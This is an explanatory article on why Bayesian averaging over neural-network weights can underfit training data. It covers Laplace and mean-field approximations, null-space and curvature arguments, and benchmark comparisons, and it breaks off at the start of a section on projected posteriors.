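# Why a model that fits its training data well can still report high uncertainty: the underfitting problem in uncertainty estimation

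## What it means for an uncertainty estimate to underfit

Uncertainty estimation is the study of how far to trust each prediction of a machine learning model. A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. One large family of methods samples several of these settings, averages their predictions, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The average often fits the training data worse than the single network that ordinary training produces. Even when that network has learned its training examples almost perfectly, the estimated uncertainty on those examples can be high. Researchers call this underfitting, and they disagree about its cause.

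When the reported uncertainty is high, a human can step in before anyone acts on the prediction, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Suppose a clothing retailer uses a network to name the garment in each product photograph, and sends every photograph with a confidence below 80 per cent to an employee. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) report figures in *Bayes without Underfitting* that suggest how underfitting could disrupt this arrangement. They trained a small classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories, and tested it on fresh pictures from the same set. The trained network had an average confidence of 93.8 per cent and was right 89.7 per cent of the time. They then averaged predictions over a range of weight settings around that network, using the diagonal Laplace approximation,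 a popular method that takes little compute. Average confidence fell to 73.5 per cent, below the retailer's threshold, and accuracy fell to 85.5 per cent.

The retailer's employee would probably now receive far more photographs, many of which the plain network had classified correctly. The plain network's confidence was about four points higher than its accuracy, while the average's confidence is twelve points lower than its accuracy. Such mismatches are usually summarized by the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. A drop in confidence alone might be put down to caution, but accuracy dropped too, so the averaging has made the predictions themselves worse.

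The damage varies considerably between datasets. Miani and colleagues found that the same method changed almost nothing on photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, accuracy fell from 89.4 to 87.2 per cent, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The drop in confidence on Fashion-MNIST is much larger than such variation, and it appeared even though they had searched a grid of values for the setting that controls the width of the cloud.

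### From one network to an average over many

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $f(\theta, x)$ is its output and $D$ is the training data. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the labels in the training data. Training searches for weights that make the likelihood large, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss in classification and the squared error in regression with Gaussian noise.

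Ordinary training usually also penalises large weights, which is called weight decay. This penalty can be interpreted as a prior, $p(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses a preference among weights before seeing the data. In the August 2026 lecture *Bayesian deep learning*, Hauberg shows that a Gaussian prior around zero amounts to weight decay, because the logarithm of such a prior is, up to a constant, a negative multiple of the sum of squared weights. Training with weight decay therefore finds the weights that maximise $p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$. These weights are called the point estimate, or the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, written $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. Hauberg adds that this interpretation changes nothing about uncertainty, because training still produces only one network, with no way to represent uncertainty about its weights.

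Bayes' rule turns the same product into a full distribution over weights, the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The point estimate is the peak of this distribution. A Bayesian prediction uses all of it and weights each network's answer by the plausibility of that network:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

In practice, practitioners draw perhaps a few dozen weight settings from the posterior, run the input through each resulting network, and average the probabilities. If the point estimate gives "coat" a probability of 0.95 but three draws give it 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, the averaged prediction is 0.65.

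The exact posterior is too hard to compute for any network of useful size, so people use a simpler distribution, the approximate posterior $q(\theta)$, in its place. The Laplace approximation is among the simplest. It centers a Gaussian on the weights found by ordinary training and makes it narrow in directions where the loss curves upward sharply and wide where the loss curves gently. The Gaussian's full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which means a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. The diagonal version, used in the Fashion-MNIST example, keeps one number per weight and discards all correlations between weights.

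### Two sources of doubt

An averaged prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the label for the same input that remains however much data one collects. It can come from careless annotators or from ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred picture that could equally well show a shirt or a short coat and that competent people would label differently. The second is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data or knowledge could remove. A network that has never seen a kimono should give uncertain predictions for one, and training it on a few hundred labelled kimonos would remove that uncertainty.

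For a numerical answer the two add up exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big).$$

The first term is the noise that each sampled network predicts, averaged over the networks. The second is how much the networks' mean predictions vary across weights drawn from the posterior. At a training input, this second term is called the training-point variance. As the amount of training data grows without limit, the posterior concentrates and the second term shrinks to zero, while the noise term remains.

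The arithmetic is exact, but Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split is partly a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as noise under one choice of model and input features and as model uncertainty under another. For example, whether a garment is a shirt or a coat may be irreducibly unclear from a photograph of the front but obvious once a photograph of the back is added.

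Averaging is attractive because it estimates model uncertainty, which should be high on inputs unlike anything in the training data. The usual score for this is the AUROC, the probability that an uncertainty measure ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Temperature

Much of the evidence about underfitting comes from making the posterior narrower or wider on purpose. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, write the tempered posterior as

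$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\big)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. An equivalent form is $\exp(-U(\theta)/T)$, with $U(\theta) = -\log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta)$, which up to scaling and an additive constant is the training loss with its weight-decay term. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Below 1 the posterior is "cold", which means sharper: if one weight setting is four times as plausible as another at $T = 1$, it is sixteen times as plausible at $T = 1/2$. Above 1 the posterior is "warm" and flatter. When the posterior is Gaussian, the temperature simply multiplies its variance, so $T = 1/4$ halves its width in every direction.

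Changing the temperature does not move the posterior's peak, because raising a function to a positive power does not move its maximum. As $T$ approaches zero, the posterior shrinks onto its highest peak, and the average becomes the prediction of a single network again. Lowering $T$ from 1 toward 0 therefore moves from full Bayesian averaging toward no averaging. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that predictions on new data are often best at a temperature below 1, which researchers call the cold posterior effect.

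Terminology varies between papers. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) uses "cold" for the case above, in which the exponent applies to both likelihood and prior, and "tempered" when it applies only to the likelihood. The distinction matters because sharpening only the likelihood has the same effect as counting every training example $1/T$ times, which weakens the prior relative to the likelihood and can shift the posterior's peak.

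### The formal definition, and its condition

Miani and colleagues define underfitting by comparing the average with the point estimate on the training inputs. An approximate posterior $q$ underfits when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[f(\theta, x)\big] \neq f(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, x) \quad \text{for } x \in D.$$

Taken literally, any difference at all would count, but in words they speak of a significant deviation. The restriction to training inputs is deliberate. On a new picture, the average might differ from the point estimate because the picture is odd and the extra doubt is deserved. On a picture that the network has already studied together with its correct answer, that excuse is mostly gone. (The Fashion-MNIST figures come from test pictures, so they show a consequence of underfitting and do not check the definition directly.)

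A complication arises with a simplification that many of these methods use. The linearised network replaces the real one by its first-order approximation around the point estimate:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta, x) = f(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}}),$$

where $J(x)$ holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to each weight. If $q$ is a Gaussian around the point estimate, upward and downward deviations cancel, and the mean output equals the point estimate's output at every input. By the letter of the definition, a linearised network with such a posterior can never underfit. Miani and colleagues therefore judge these networks by the training-point variance.

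In classification, variance in the scores can lower a model's confidence even when the mean score stays the same. Suppose a two-class network converts a raw score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so that a score of 3 gives 95 per cent. If two equally likely draws from the posterior give scores of 0 and 6, the mean score is still 3, but the probabilities are 50 per cent and 99.8 per cent, which average to 75 per cent. Posterior underfitting can therefore be defined as what happens when averaging over the posterior predicts the training data worse, or less confidently, than the point estimate does.

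Miani and colleagues restrict their definition to data with little label noise. Their small example of this case fits a quadratic curve, $y = a + bx + cx^2$, to two exact observations, say at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Three coefficients and two observations leave one degree of freedom. Adding any multiple of $x^2 - x$ to the curve keeps the fit perfect, because that expression is zero at both points. Parameter changes like this, which leave every training prediction of the linearised network the same, make up its null space. All the remaining uncertainty should lie in this null space. The sampled curves should therefore agree exactly at 0 and 1, where any disagreement is a fault, and spread out elsewhere (adding the expression once moves the prediction at $x = 2$ by 2).

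The definition treats the point estimate as correct, which is fair only where the labels are reliable enough. Suppose an input has four independent labels, each with an error of standard deviation 1. Their mean is the natural estimate, but its error still has standard deviation 0.5, so a posterior with no variance at that training input would be overconfident. Or suppose an annotator has labelled a boot as a sandal, and the network is large enough to have memorised the mistake. The point estimate then predicts "sandal" with near certainty, and a less certain averaged prediction is closer to the truth. Miani and colleagues argue that low-noise data are the most prominent case in deep learning, and they leave the high-noise case open. Whether a particular dataset's labels are reliable enough is an empirical question, and much of the dispute over underfitting depends on the answer.

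### When the model itself has underfitted

Model underfitting, the older and more common sense of the word, means that the trained model itself has missed structure in the data, so the error is in the point estimate.

*Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a regression task that shows how a model itself can underfit. The target is the sum of two waves, $\sin(10c) + \sin(75c)$, for $c$ between 0 and 1. The slow wave completes about one and a half cycles over this range and the fast one about twelve. In one version, the data points scatter around the target with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Networks tend to learn broad trends before fine detail, so if training stops early, the fitted curve follows the slow wave and misses the fast one. A curve that has learned only the slow wave has a root-mean-square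 error of about 0.7, seven times the standard deviation of the noise. A wide uncertainty band around this underfitted curve is appropriate because the curve really is wrong by about that much.

A network that has trained long enough to follow every ripple in the data can still have a badly chosen posterior around its weights. If we sample a few dozen weight settings from that posterior, some of the resulting curves pass above the crests and others cut across them, so their average is flatter than the data and the band around it is wide. This is posterior underfitting. A network that underfits the data itself can produce nearly the same plot, with a smooth line inside a broad band. Plotting the point estimate as well distinguishes the two cases, because it follows the ripple only if the network has fit the data.

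The two faults have opposite remedies. When the posterior underfits, the point estimate is good and the averaging should stay closer to it, for example by lowering the temperature. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) recommends this as a direct remedy for an underfitting posterior, and proves that without underfitting there is no cold posterior effect. When the model underfits, the point estimate has to change, through longer training, more data or a more flexible network. Sharma and colleagues found that as a model resolves more of the target, its error and surplus variance shrink together.

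The wrong repair can make things worse. Cooling the posterior of the network that missed the ripple leaves the peak where it is. The sampled curves gather more tightly around the same smooth line, which is still off by 0.7, so the thinner band removes a deserved warning without reducing the error. Nor does a larger network fix a posterior that underfits. Hauberg reports in a lecture that Laplace approximations have worked passably on small networks but fail badly on larger ones, and that other approximations follow the same pattern. A lecture's illustrations are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison across sizes, but they suggest that adding capacity is not the remedy.

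A user who sees high uncertainty on well-learned training data has to find its source before addressing it. Researchers have offered three main explanations. Miani and colleagues argue that the approximate posterior has the wrong shape because it spreads into weight directions that disturb the training predictions, while the data leave freedom only in the null space. Adlam and colleagues, and later Kapoor and colleagues, argue that the likelihood assumes more label noise than carefully curated datasets contain. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) includes this view in its review of the cold posterior effect. The third explanation is that the model has not fitted as well as it seems. Its main support comes from Sharma and colleagues, who study conditional flow models (networks that generate a range of possible answers to each input) and attribute the extra spread in those answers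 to structure the network has not yet learned.

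## The case that the posterior approximation has the wrong shape

The Laplace approximation rarely underfits outside neural networks, but on neural networks it often fails badly. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) traces to Neil Lawrence's 2001 doctoral thesis the complaint that the approximation places substantial probability on weights whose predictions miss the training data. The exact posterior should not do this when labels are nearly noiseless, because weights that contradict such labels have a tiny likelihood. On this view, Bayesian inference is sound, but the approximation to the posterior has the wrong shape. It may ignore how weights compensate for one another, and it spreads along straight lines even though the set of well-fitting networks is curved.

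### Where the Gaussian gets its width

Let $U(\theta)$ be the training loss with its weight-decay term, as in the definition of temperature. Training ends at $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, where the slope of $U$ is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion around that point has only a constant and a quadratic term:

$$U(\theta) \approx U(\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}}).$$

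$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The posterior is proportional to $\exp(-U)$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$.

Real training never reaches a slope of exactly zero, but Hauberg dismisses this as a cause of the bad fit because correcting for the leftover slope makes no useful difference in reasonably well-optimised networks. He takes more seriously the possibility that $H^{-1}$ is not a valid covariance matrix. A covariance matrix cannot contain negative variances, but $H^{-1}$ does when the loss curves downward in some directions, as it can in a neural network.

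The usual repair starts by splitting the Hessian. For one training example, the likelihood's contribution is

$$J(x)^\top \Lambda\, J(x) \;-\; \sum_c r_c\, \nabla^2_\theta f_c(\theta, x).$$

$J(x)$ holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights, as before. $\Lambda$ measures how sharply the likelihood penalises a change in the outputs. The number $r_c$ is a residual for output $c$, which is zero when the network fits that example perfectly. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN, keeps the first term and drops the second. Summed over the training set, with a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\alpha$ on every weight, it gives

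$$G = \sum_n J(x_n)^\top \Lambda_n J(x_n), \qquad q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\, (G+\alpha I)^{-1}\big).$$

$G$ never has negative eigenvalues, so the approximation is always a proper Gaussian. Hauberg calls the step important but reports that the sampled networks look as bad as before.

The variance along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $1/(\lambda+\alpha)$. Directions with large eigenvalues change the training predictions a lot, so the Gaussian is narrow along them. Directions with eigenvalue zero form the null space of the linearised network. The training data don't constrain these directions, so the variance along them stays at its prior value, $1/\alpha$.

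In two-class classification with predicted probability $p$, $\Lambda$ equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. A classifier that predicts its training labels with near certainty therefore has very little curvature, which makes its Gaussian wide. The exact posterior is also wide there, but lopsided. If the raw score for the correct class is 7, raising it by 14 leaves the probability of the label close to 1, while lowering it by 14 cuts that probability to about 0.001. A symmetric Gaussian assigns both changes the same density.

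### Ignored correlations

As an example, suppose a model with 1,000 weights predicts $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the sum of each weight times its matching input feature. Under the prior, the weights are independent and each has variance 1. The only training input has all 1,000 features equal to 1, and its label has noise variance 0.01. Because the model is linear in its weights, the Laplace approximation with the full GGN is exact.

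The posterior's precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance, is $I + 100\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and 100 is one over the noise variance. Inverting it gives a training-point variance of

$$\frac{1000}{1 + 100 \times 1000} = \frac{1000}{100001} \approx 0.01.$$

One noisy observation has determined the prediction about as precisely as its noise allows, but it has hardly narrowed down any individual weight. Each weight still has a variance of 0.999, almost the 1 it started with. The information from the observation is in the covariances. Every pair of weights now has a covariance of about −0.001, because if one weight is higher than expected, the others must be slightly lower to keep the sum right. The covariance matrix has 999,000 such entries, which together contribute about −998.99 to the variance of the sum. The individual weights contribute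 999.00, so the sum has a variance of about 0.01.

The diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal of the precision matrix, where every entry is 101. Each weight therefore gets a variance of $1/101$. With no covariances to offset these variances, the variance at the training point is $1000/101 \approx 9.9$, which is 990 times too large.

Now suppose a new input has features that alternate between +1 and −1. The model's prediction for this input depends on a combination of weights unrelated to their sum, but the training example constrained only the sum.

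| Input | Exact variance | Diagonal variance |
|---|---|---|
| All ones (the training input) | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

The exact posterior gives a hundred thousand times more uncertainty for the unfamiliar input than for the familiar one. The diagonal version gives an uncertainty of 9.9 for both, and for every other input made of +1s and −1s, so it can't be used to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

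No choice of prior fixes the diagonal approximation. With prior precision $\alpha$, the diagonal variance is $1000/(\alpha + 100)$, so reducing it to 0.01 requires $\alpha = 99{,}900$. The alternating input then also has a variance of 0.01, and the model is nearly certain about everything. Roy and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. They found that diagonal Laplace needs a high prior precision to avoid severe underfitting and often becomes almost deterministic as a result, so they left it out of their CIFAR-10 comparison.

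Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) measured this fault fairly cleanly in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. They ran small networks on eight standard classification tasks and made predictions with the linearised network, which rules out errors from curvature. When they replaced the full covariance with the diagonal one, the log loss on test data (the average negative log probability of the correct label, so lower is better) rose on all eight tasks, though on some the rise was within the noise. It rose from 0.428 to 0.618 for recognising vehicles from their outlines, and from 0.250 to 0.409 for recognising handwritten digits.

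### The same fault in variational inference

Variational inference finds its approximate posterior by optimisation, whereas the Laplace method derives one from the curvature at a single point. The popular mean-field version of variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. It adjusts the means and variances to make the expected training loss small while keeping the distribution close to the prior, as measured by the KL divergence.

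In the linear example, the mean-field optimum matches the diagonal Laplace answer, with a variance of $1/101$ for each weight and 9.9 for the prediction at the training input. *On the Detrimental Effect of Invariances in the Likelihood for Variational Inference* (Kurle, Herbrich, Januschowski and colleagues, 2022) analyses a closely related case, a linear model with one data point. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the training prediction unchanged, but independent Gaussians cannot represent that trade-off. The mean-field objective penalises this failure, and the penalty vanishes as the approximation returns to the prior, so the optimisation favours approximations that learn too little from the data.

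The mean-field approximation gets worse as the model grows. Networks usually scale the signals between layers so that outputs stay the same size however many units a layer has. In the linear example, this means dividing each feature by $\sqrt{1000}$. Each weight's mean-field variance is then $1/(1 + 100/1000) \approx 0.91$. The mean-field variance at the training point is also about 0.91, while the exact value there is 0.0099. With a million weights, the mean-field value is 0.9999, almost equal to the prior variance of 1, so the label has practically no effect on the reported uncertainty.

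The mean prediction still fits the data in that example, but in some wide networks it fails too. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma, Burt and colleagues, 2022) proves this for fully connected networks with Gaussian label noise and an odd activation function, such as tanh, for which flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. As the layers grow wider, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior. In rough outline, every hidden unit has an average activation of zero under the prior. Since mean-field weights are independent, the expected output is the sum of each unit's average activation times its average outgoing weight. To fit the labels, both averages have to move away from zero in many units at once, but for any fixed divergence from the prior, the largest possible sum shrinks toward zero as the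 width grows.

The theorem's bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size, and its conclusion can fail when the activation function is not odd, so it does not cover the widely used ReLU. Measurements on small networks are still consistent with the conclusion. Immer and colleagues tested tanh networks with only 50 units per layer on eight tasks, and mean-field inference had a higher test log loss than the point estimate on seven and tied on the other.

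### Ignored curvature

If lost correlations were the whole trouble, the full covariance would cure it. On a real network the full covariance can do more damage than the diagonal one. A network with two weights is enough to show why. Roy and colleagues use

$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. At $x = 1$ with weights $(1, 1)$ the prediction is 1, and its slope with respect to each weight is also 1. Moving the weights by $(0.5, -0.5)$ therefore leaves the linearised prediction at $1 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$. The real network predicts $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. A step twice as long takes the weights to $(2, 0)$, where the real prediction is 0 and the linearised one is still 1.

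Multiplying one weight by a positive number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the real prediction unchanged at every input. This is called a reparameterisation of the function. For example, $(1, 1)$ can become $(1.5, 0.667)$ or $(2, 0.5)$. These points lie on the hyperbola $w_1 w_2 = 1$. A Gaussian can stretch along the null space, which is the straight line tangent to the hyperbola at $(1, 1)$, but it cannot bend to follow the hyperbola itself.

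Suppose the one training example has $x = 1$, a label of about 1 and noise variance 0.01, and the prior has unit variance. The full Laplace Gaussian then has variance 1 along the line and about 0.005 across it. Averaging the real network over this Gaussian gives a prediction of about 0.57, more than four noise standard deviations from the label. The errors don't cancel because a small step of size $t$ along the line changes the prediction from 1 to $(1+t)(1-t) = 1 - t^2$, which is lower in either direction. So both the average prediction and the spread around it are wrong.

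This can happen in far more directions in a large network. If a network has $P$ weights and the data constrain $k$ directions, the Gaussian has the prior's full width in the other $P - k$. With a million weights, 10,000 constrained directions and a prior variance of 1, a typical sample lies about 995 units from the point estimate, almost entirely along directions that are harmless only while the linear approximation holds. This would explain why the problem gets worse as networks get larger and deeper. Immer and colleagues found that averaging the real network over the Laplace posterior performed even worse for deeper architectures on a two-dimensional toy problem, while the linearised network gave similar results at every depth.

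Roy and colleagues point out that the uncertainty reported by the straight Gaussian also depends on which of many equivalent weight settings the optimiser finds. Weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ define exactly the same function, so a method that measures uncertainty about the function should report the same uncertainty for both. But starting from $(1, 1)$, a step of length 1 along the null direction halves the real prediction. Starting from $(10, 0.1)$, where the null direction runs almost entirely along the first weight, a step of the same length lowers it by only about 1 per cent. Weight decay reduces the problem in this tiny example because it favours the balanced pair, $(1, 1)$, but it does not make the Gaussian invariant to the choice between equivalent weights.

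### Why a cruder model fits better

Linearised Laplace draws weights from the same Gaussian as sampled Laplace but feeds them to the linearised network instead of the real one. It seems odd that this extra approximation should improve the fit, and for several years nobody had a good explanation.

The two-weight network supplies most of the answer. A step along the null direction changes the real prediction and leaves the linearised one at 1, so the enormous width of the Gaussian along that line does no harm on training data. More generally, one can split any sampled set of weights into the point estimate, a part inside the null space and a part outside it. At a training input the linearised network ignores the null-space part completely:

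$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta_{\text{MAP}} + \theta_{\text{null}} + \theta_{\text{rest}}, x) = f_{\text{lin}}(\theta_{\text{MAP}} + \theta_{\text{rest}}, x).$$

This works because $G$ is built from the same slopes $J$ that define the linearised network, so the Gaussian is wide in exactly the directions that don't affect the linearised network's output. A diagonal covariance breaks this match. Roy and colleagues observe that diagonal Laplace improves much less with linearising. The example with 1,000 weights suggests the same, since a diagonal covariance failed there even though the model was already linear.

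Immer and colleagues arrive at the same remedy by a different argument. The GGN drops the term that contains the residuals and the network's second derivatives. This is justified if either all residuals are zero, which they consider unrealistic and a sign of overfitting, or the network is linear in its weights. Under the second justification, the Gaussian is the posterior of the linearised network, so it is inconsistent to make predictions with the original network. They say the underfitting is not a failure of the Gaussian as such. Roy and colleagues, however, blame the Gaussian because it does not follow the real network's curves. The two diagnoses differ less than they sound, since both identify a mismatch between a straight distribution and a curved model, which can be addressed by linearising the model or using a curved distribution.

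A small experiment by Immer and colleagues shows this mismatch. Their data switch from class 0 to class 1 as $x$ passes zero, and the model, $f(x) = 5\tanh(wx+b)$, has only a slope and a shift. With so few parameters, they could draw 100,000 samples from the true posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. The true posterior is skewed and contains only positive slopes, because a negative slope would get the classes backwards. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric and includes some negative slopes. In the original model, samples with negative slopes predict class 1 on the left and class 0 on the right, which pulls the average prediction toward 50 per cent everywhere. In the linearised model, the same samples extrapolate the behaviour near the point estimate, and the average prediction closely resembles the one from the true posterior.

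On CIFAR-10, the point estimate of Immer and colleagues had a test accuracy of 80.9 per cent. Sampled Laplace had 21.7 per cent, on a task with ten classes, and linearised Laplace with the same Gaussian had 81.4 per cent. They also tried an older fix that narrows the Gaussian without linearising the network. This restored accuracy to 80.8 per cent, so narrowing the distribution also fixes the underfitting. But its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.783, no better than the point estimate's 0.792, while linearised Laplace reached 0.843. The gap was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the narrower Gaussian reached 0.947 and linearised Laplace 0.955, both well above the point estimate's 0.864. The CIFAR-10 result favours the view that shape matters as well as width, and the Fashion-MNIST result is close to neutral.

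Linearising does not always prevent underfitting either. On the handwritten digits, one of the eight small tasks, linearised Laplace with a full covariance had a log loss of 0.250, far better than the 0.875 of sampled Laplace but still considerably worse than the 0.094 of the point estimate.

### Does the null space do the damage?

Roy and colleagues tested their diagnosis by sampling from the Gaussian separately in the null space of the GGN and in the remaining directions, which isolated the suspected cause. Their first toy problem was fitting a sine curve with a network of two hidden layers of ten units, small enough to compute the GGN exactly. With the real network, the null-space samples produced the excess uncertainty around the training data. A two-class toy problem showed the same pattern.

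Roy and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with a small convolutional network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The rank of the GGN is the number of independent directions that the data constrain, and it can be no larger than the number of training examples times the number of outputs. They kept the trained network fixed and built the GGN from different-sized subsets of the training data. Fewer examples mean a lower rank and a larger null space. They then measured the training accuracy of networks sampled from each Gaussian. Accuracy rose steadily as the rank rose and the null space shrank, which their account predicts.

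The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same curve would appear if the posterior were simply too wide. Every example added to the sum raises the rank, but it also tends to enlarge the eigenvalues that are already above zero, which narrows the Gaussian in the constrained directions too. Separating the two explanations would require changing the size of the null space while holding the other widths fixed.

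The theory also assumes many more weights than training outputs, which is not true of the networks in the main benchmarks. Full MNIST has 60,000 training images with ten outputs each, so there are up to 600,000 constraints on a network with 44,000 weights, and counting alone does not guarantee a null space. Roy and colleagues rely instead on the observation that a few large eigenvalues dominate the GGN. They computed at most 2,000 directions on MNIST and treated the rest as null. If the remaining eigenvalues are small but not zero, moving the weights in those directions still slightly changes the linearised network's training outputs, and the Gaussian is wider in those directions than the exact GGN would make it.

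### A sampler that follows the curve

The alternative to straightening the network is to bend the distribution. Roy and colleagues do this with a random walk they call Laplace diffusion:

1. Start at the point estimate.
2. Compute the leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the GGN at the current weights.
3. Take a small random step within those directions, shorter where the eigenvalue is larger.
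4. Recompute the GGN at the new weights and repeat, then keep the final weights as one sample.

Sampled Laplace computes the GGN once and takes a single long jump. The walk recomputes which directions affect the training predictions after each short step, so its path can bend as those directions change. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking just one step, which is why Roy and colleagues regard it as a rough version of the same idea. The walk uses the real network throughout. In the version they benchmark, it moves only in directions that change the training predictions. A companion version follows only the curves that leave those predictions unchanged, so its variance at the training points is provably zero. The projected posterior of Miani and colleagues is similar to this companion version but moves in straight lines.

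They compared the sampler with several alternatives, using 20 sampled networks per prediction for the Laplace methods. In the table below, SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights reached near the end of training. The AUROC column shows how well networks trained on images of clothes identify handwritten digits as unfamiliar.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST log loss | AUROC, clothes against digits | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss |
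|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 90.4% | 0.279 | 0.757 | 91.3% | 0.333 |
| Sampled Laplace | 9.8% | 4.507 | 0.495 | 71.7% | 0.997 |
| Linearised Laplace | 86.2% | 0.423 | 0.625 | 86.3% | 0.614 |
| Laplace diffusion | 90.6% | 0.275 | 0.759 | 88.9% | 0.403 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 88.9% | 0.323 | 0.767 | – | – |
| Last-layer Laplace | 90.1% | 0.280 | 0.761 | 89.9% | 0.343 |
| SWAG | 91.1% | 0.259 | 0.817 | 88.4% | 0.393 |

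Sampled Laplace is no more accurate than guessing on Fashion-MNIST, while the diffusion sampler, using the same prior and the same real network, recovers essentially all of the point estimate's accuracy. This result is the best evidence at this scale that a wide distribution over weights need not underfit if it has the right shape. Sampled Laplace does less badly on CIFAR-10, but only because Roy and colleagues gave it a large prior precision, which it needed to produce meaningful samples.

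In the diagonal row, discarding all correlations gave 88.9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, where the much fuller covariance gave 9.8. Part of the difference comes from tuning, since diagonal Laplace had its own search for the prior precision. The linear example suggests another cause. There, the diagonal approximation cut each weight's variance from 0.999 to 0.0099, which made the posterior far too wide in the one direction that mattered and far too narrow in the other 999. In a curved network, being too narrow in the null space gives some protection, which is lost if the correlations are restored without dealing with the curvature.

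Two features of the comparison limit what we can conclude from it. Roy and colleagues tuned the prior precision for sampled Laplace and reused that value for the linearised and diffusion versions. That makes the three easy to compare but probably puts linearised Laplace at a disadvantage, since it matched or beat the point estimate on images when Immer and colleagues tuned it separately. The diffusion sampler also differs from sampled Laplace in two ways, because it both follows the curve and leaves out the null space. The image benchmarks include no run that leaves out the null space without following the curve, so they don't show how much following the curve contributes.

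The diffusion sampler removes the underfitting, but on these benchmarks it does only about as well as the point estimate, which involves no averaging. The two are level on Fashion-MNIST, both in fit and in detecting digits. On CIFAR-10 the point estimate fits better and also has the higher AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers (0.878 against 0.862). The sampler takes several times as much computation as an ordinary Laplace approximation because each step of the walk needs a fresh eigenvalue computation. SWAG does better than the point estimate on Fashion-MNIST without any explicit geometry. Roy and colleagues suggest that it works because the late steps of training themselves drift along and across the curves of equal prediction, in which case SWAG would approximate their diffusion with less computation. They do not test this interpretation.

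### Avoiding the problem with fewer weights

Since the approximations behave better on small models, many practitioners apply them to a small part of a large one. Most often they fix every layer except the last at its trained values and place a Gaussian over the last layer's weights only. The network's raw scores are linear in those weights, so there is no curvature to ignore, and the last layer is often small enough to keep its correlations. Both faults mostly disappear. (Not always: on CIFAR-10 the last layer was too large for Roy and colleagues, who used the final 1,000 weights.)

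Hauberg said in August 2026 that this shortcut sometimes works but that "results are hit-or-miss". The benchmark above fits that description. Last-layer Laplace avoids the underfitting, staying within 1.5 percentage points of the point estimate's accuracy on both datasets, but it barely improves on the point estimate's AUROC for digits (0.761 against 0.757). The sampled networks can disagree only about how to combine a fixed set of features. If the earlier layers turn a kimono into the same features as a coat, each sampled last layer will make the same prediction for both.

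## A posterior that cannot disturb the training predictions

Last-layer Laplace avoids underfitting by limiting which weights can vary. Miani and colleagues let every weight vary, but only in certain directions. Their projected posterior is a Gaussian confined to the null space, so its samples never change the linearised network's training predictions. They also prove that ordinary linearised Laplace always leaves some variance at the training points, which they count as underfitting. However, that variance comes from the label noise the model assumes, and exact Bayesian inference has it too.

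### A Gaussian inside the null space

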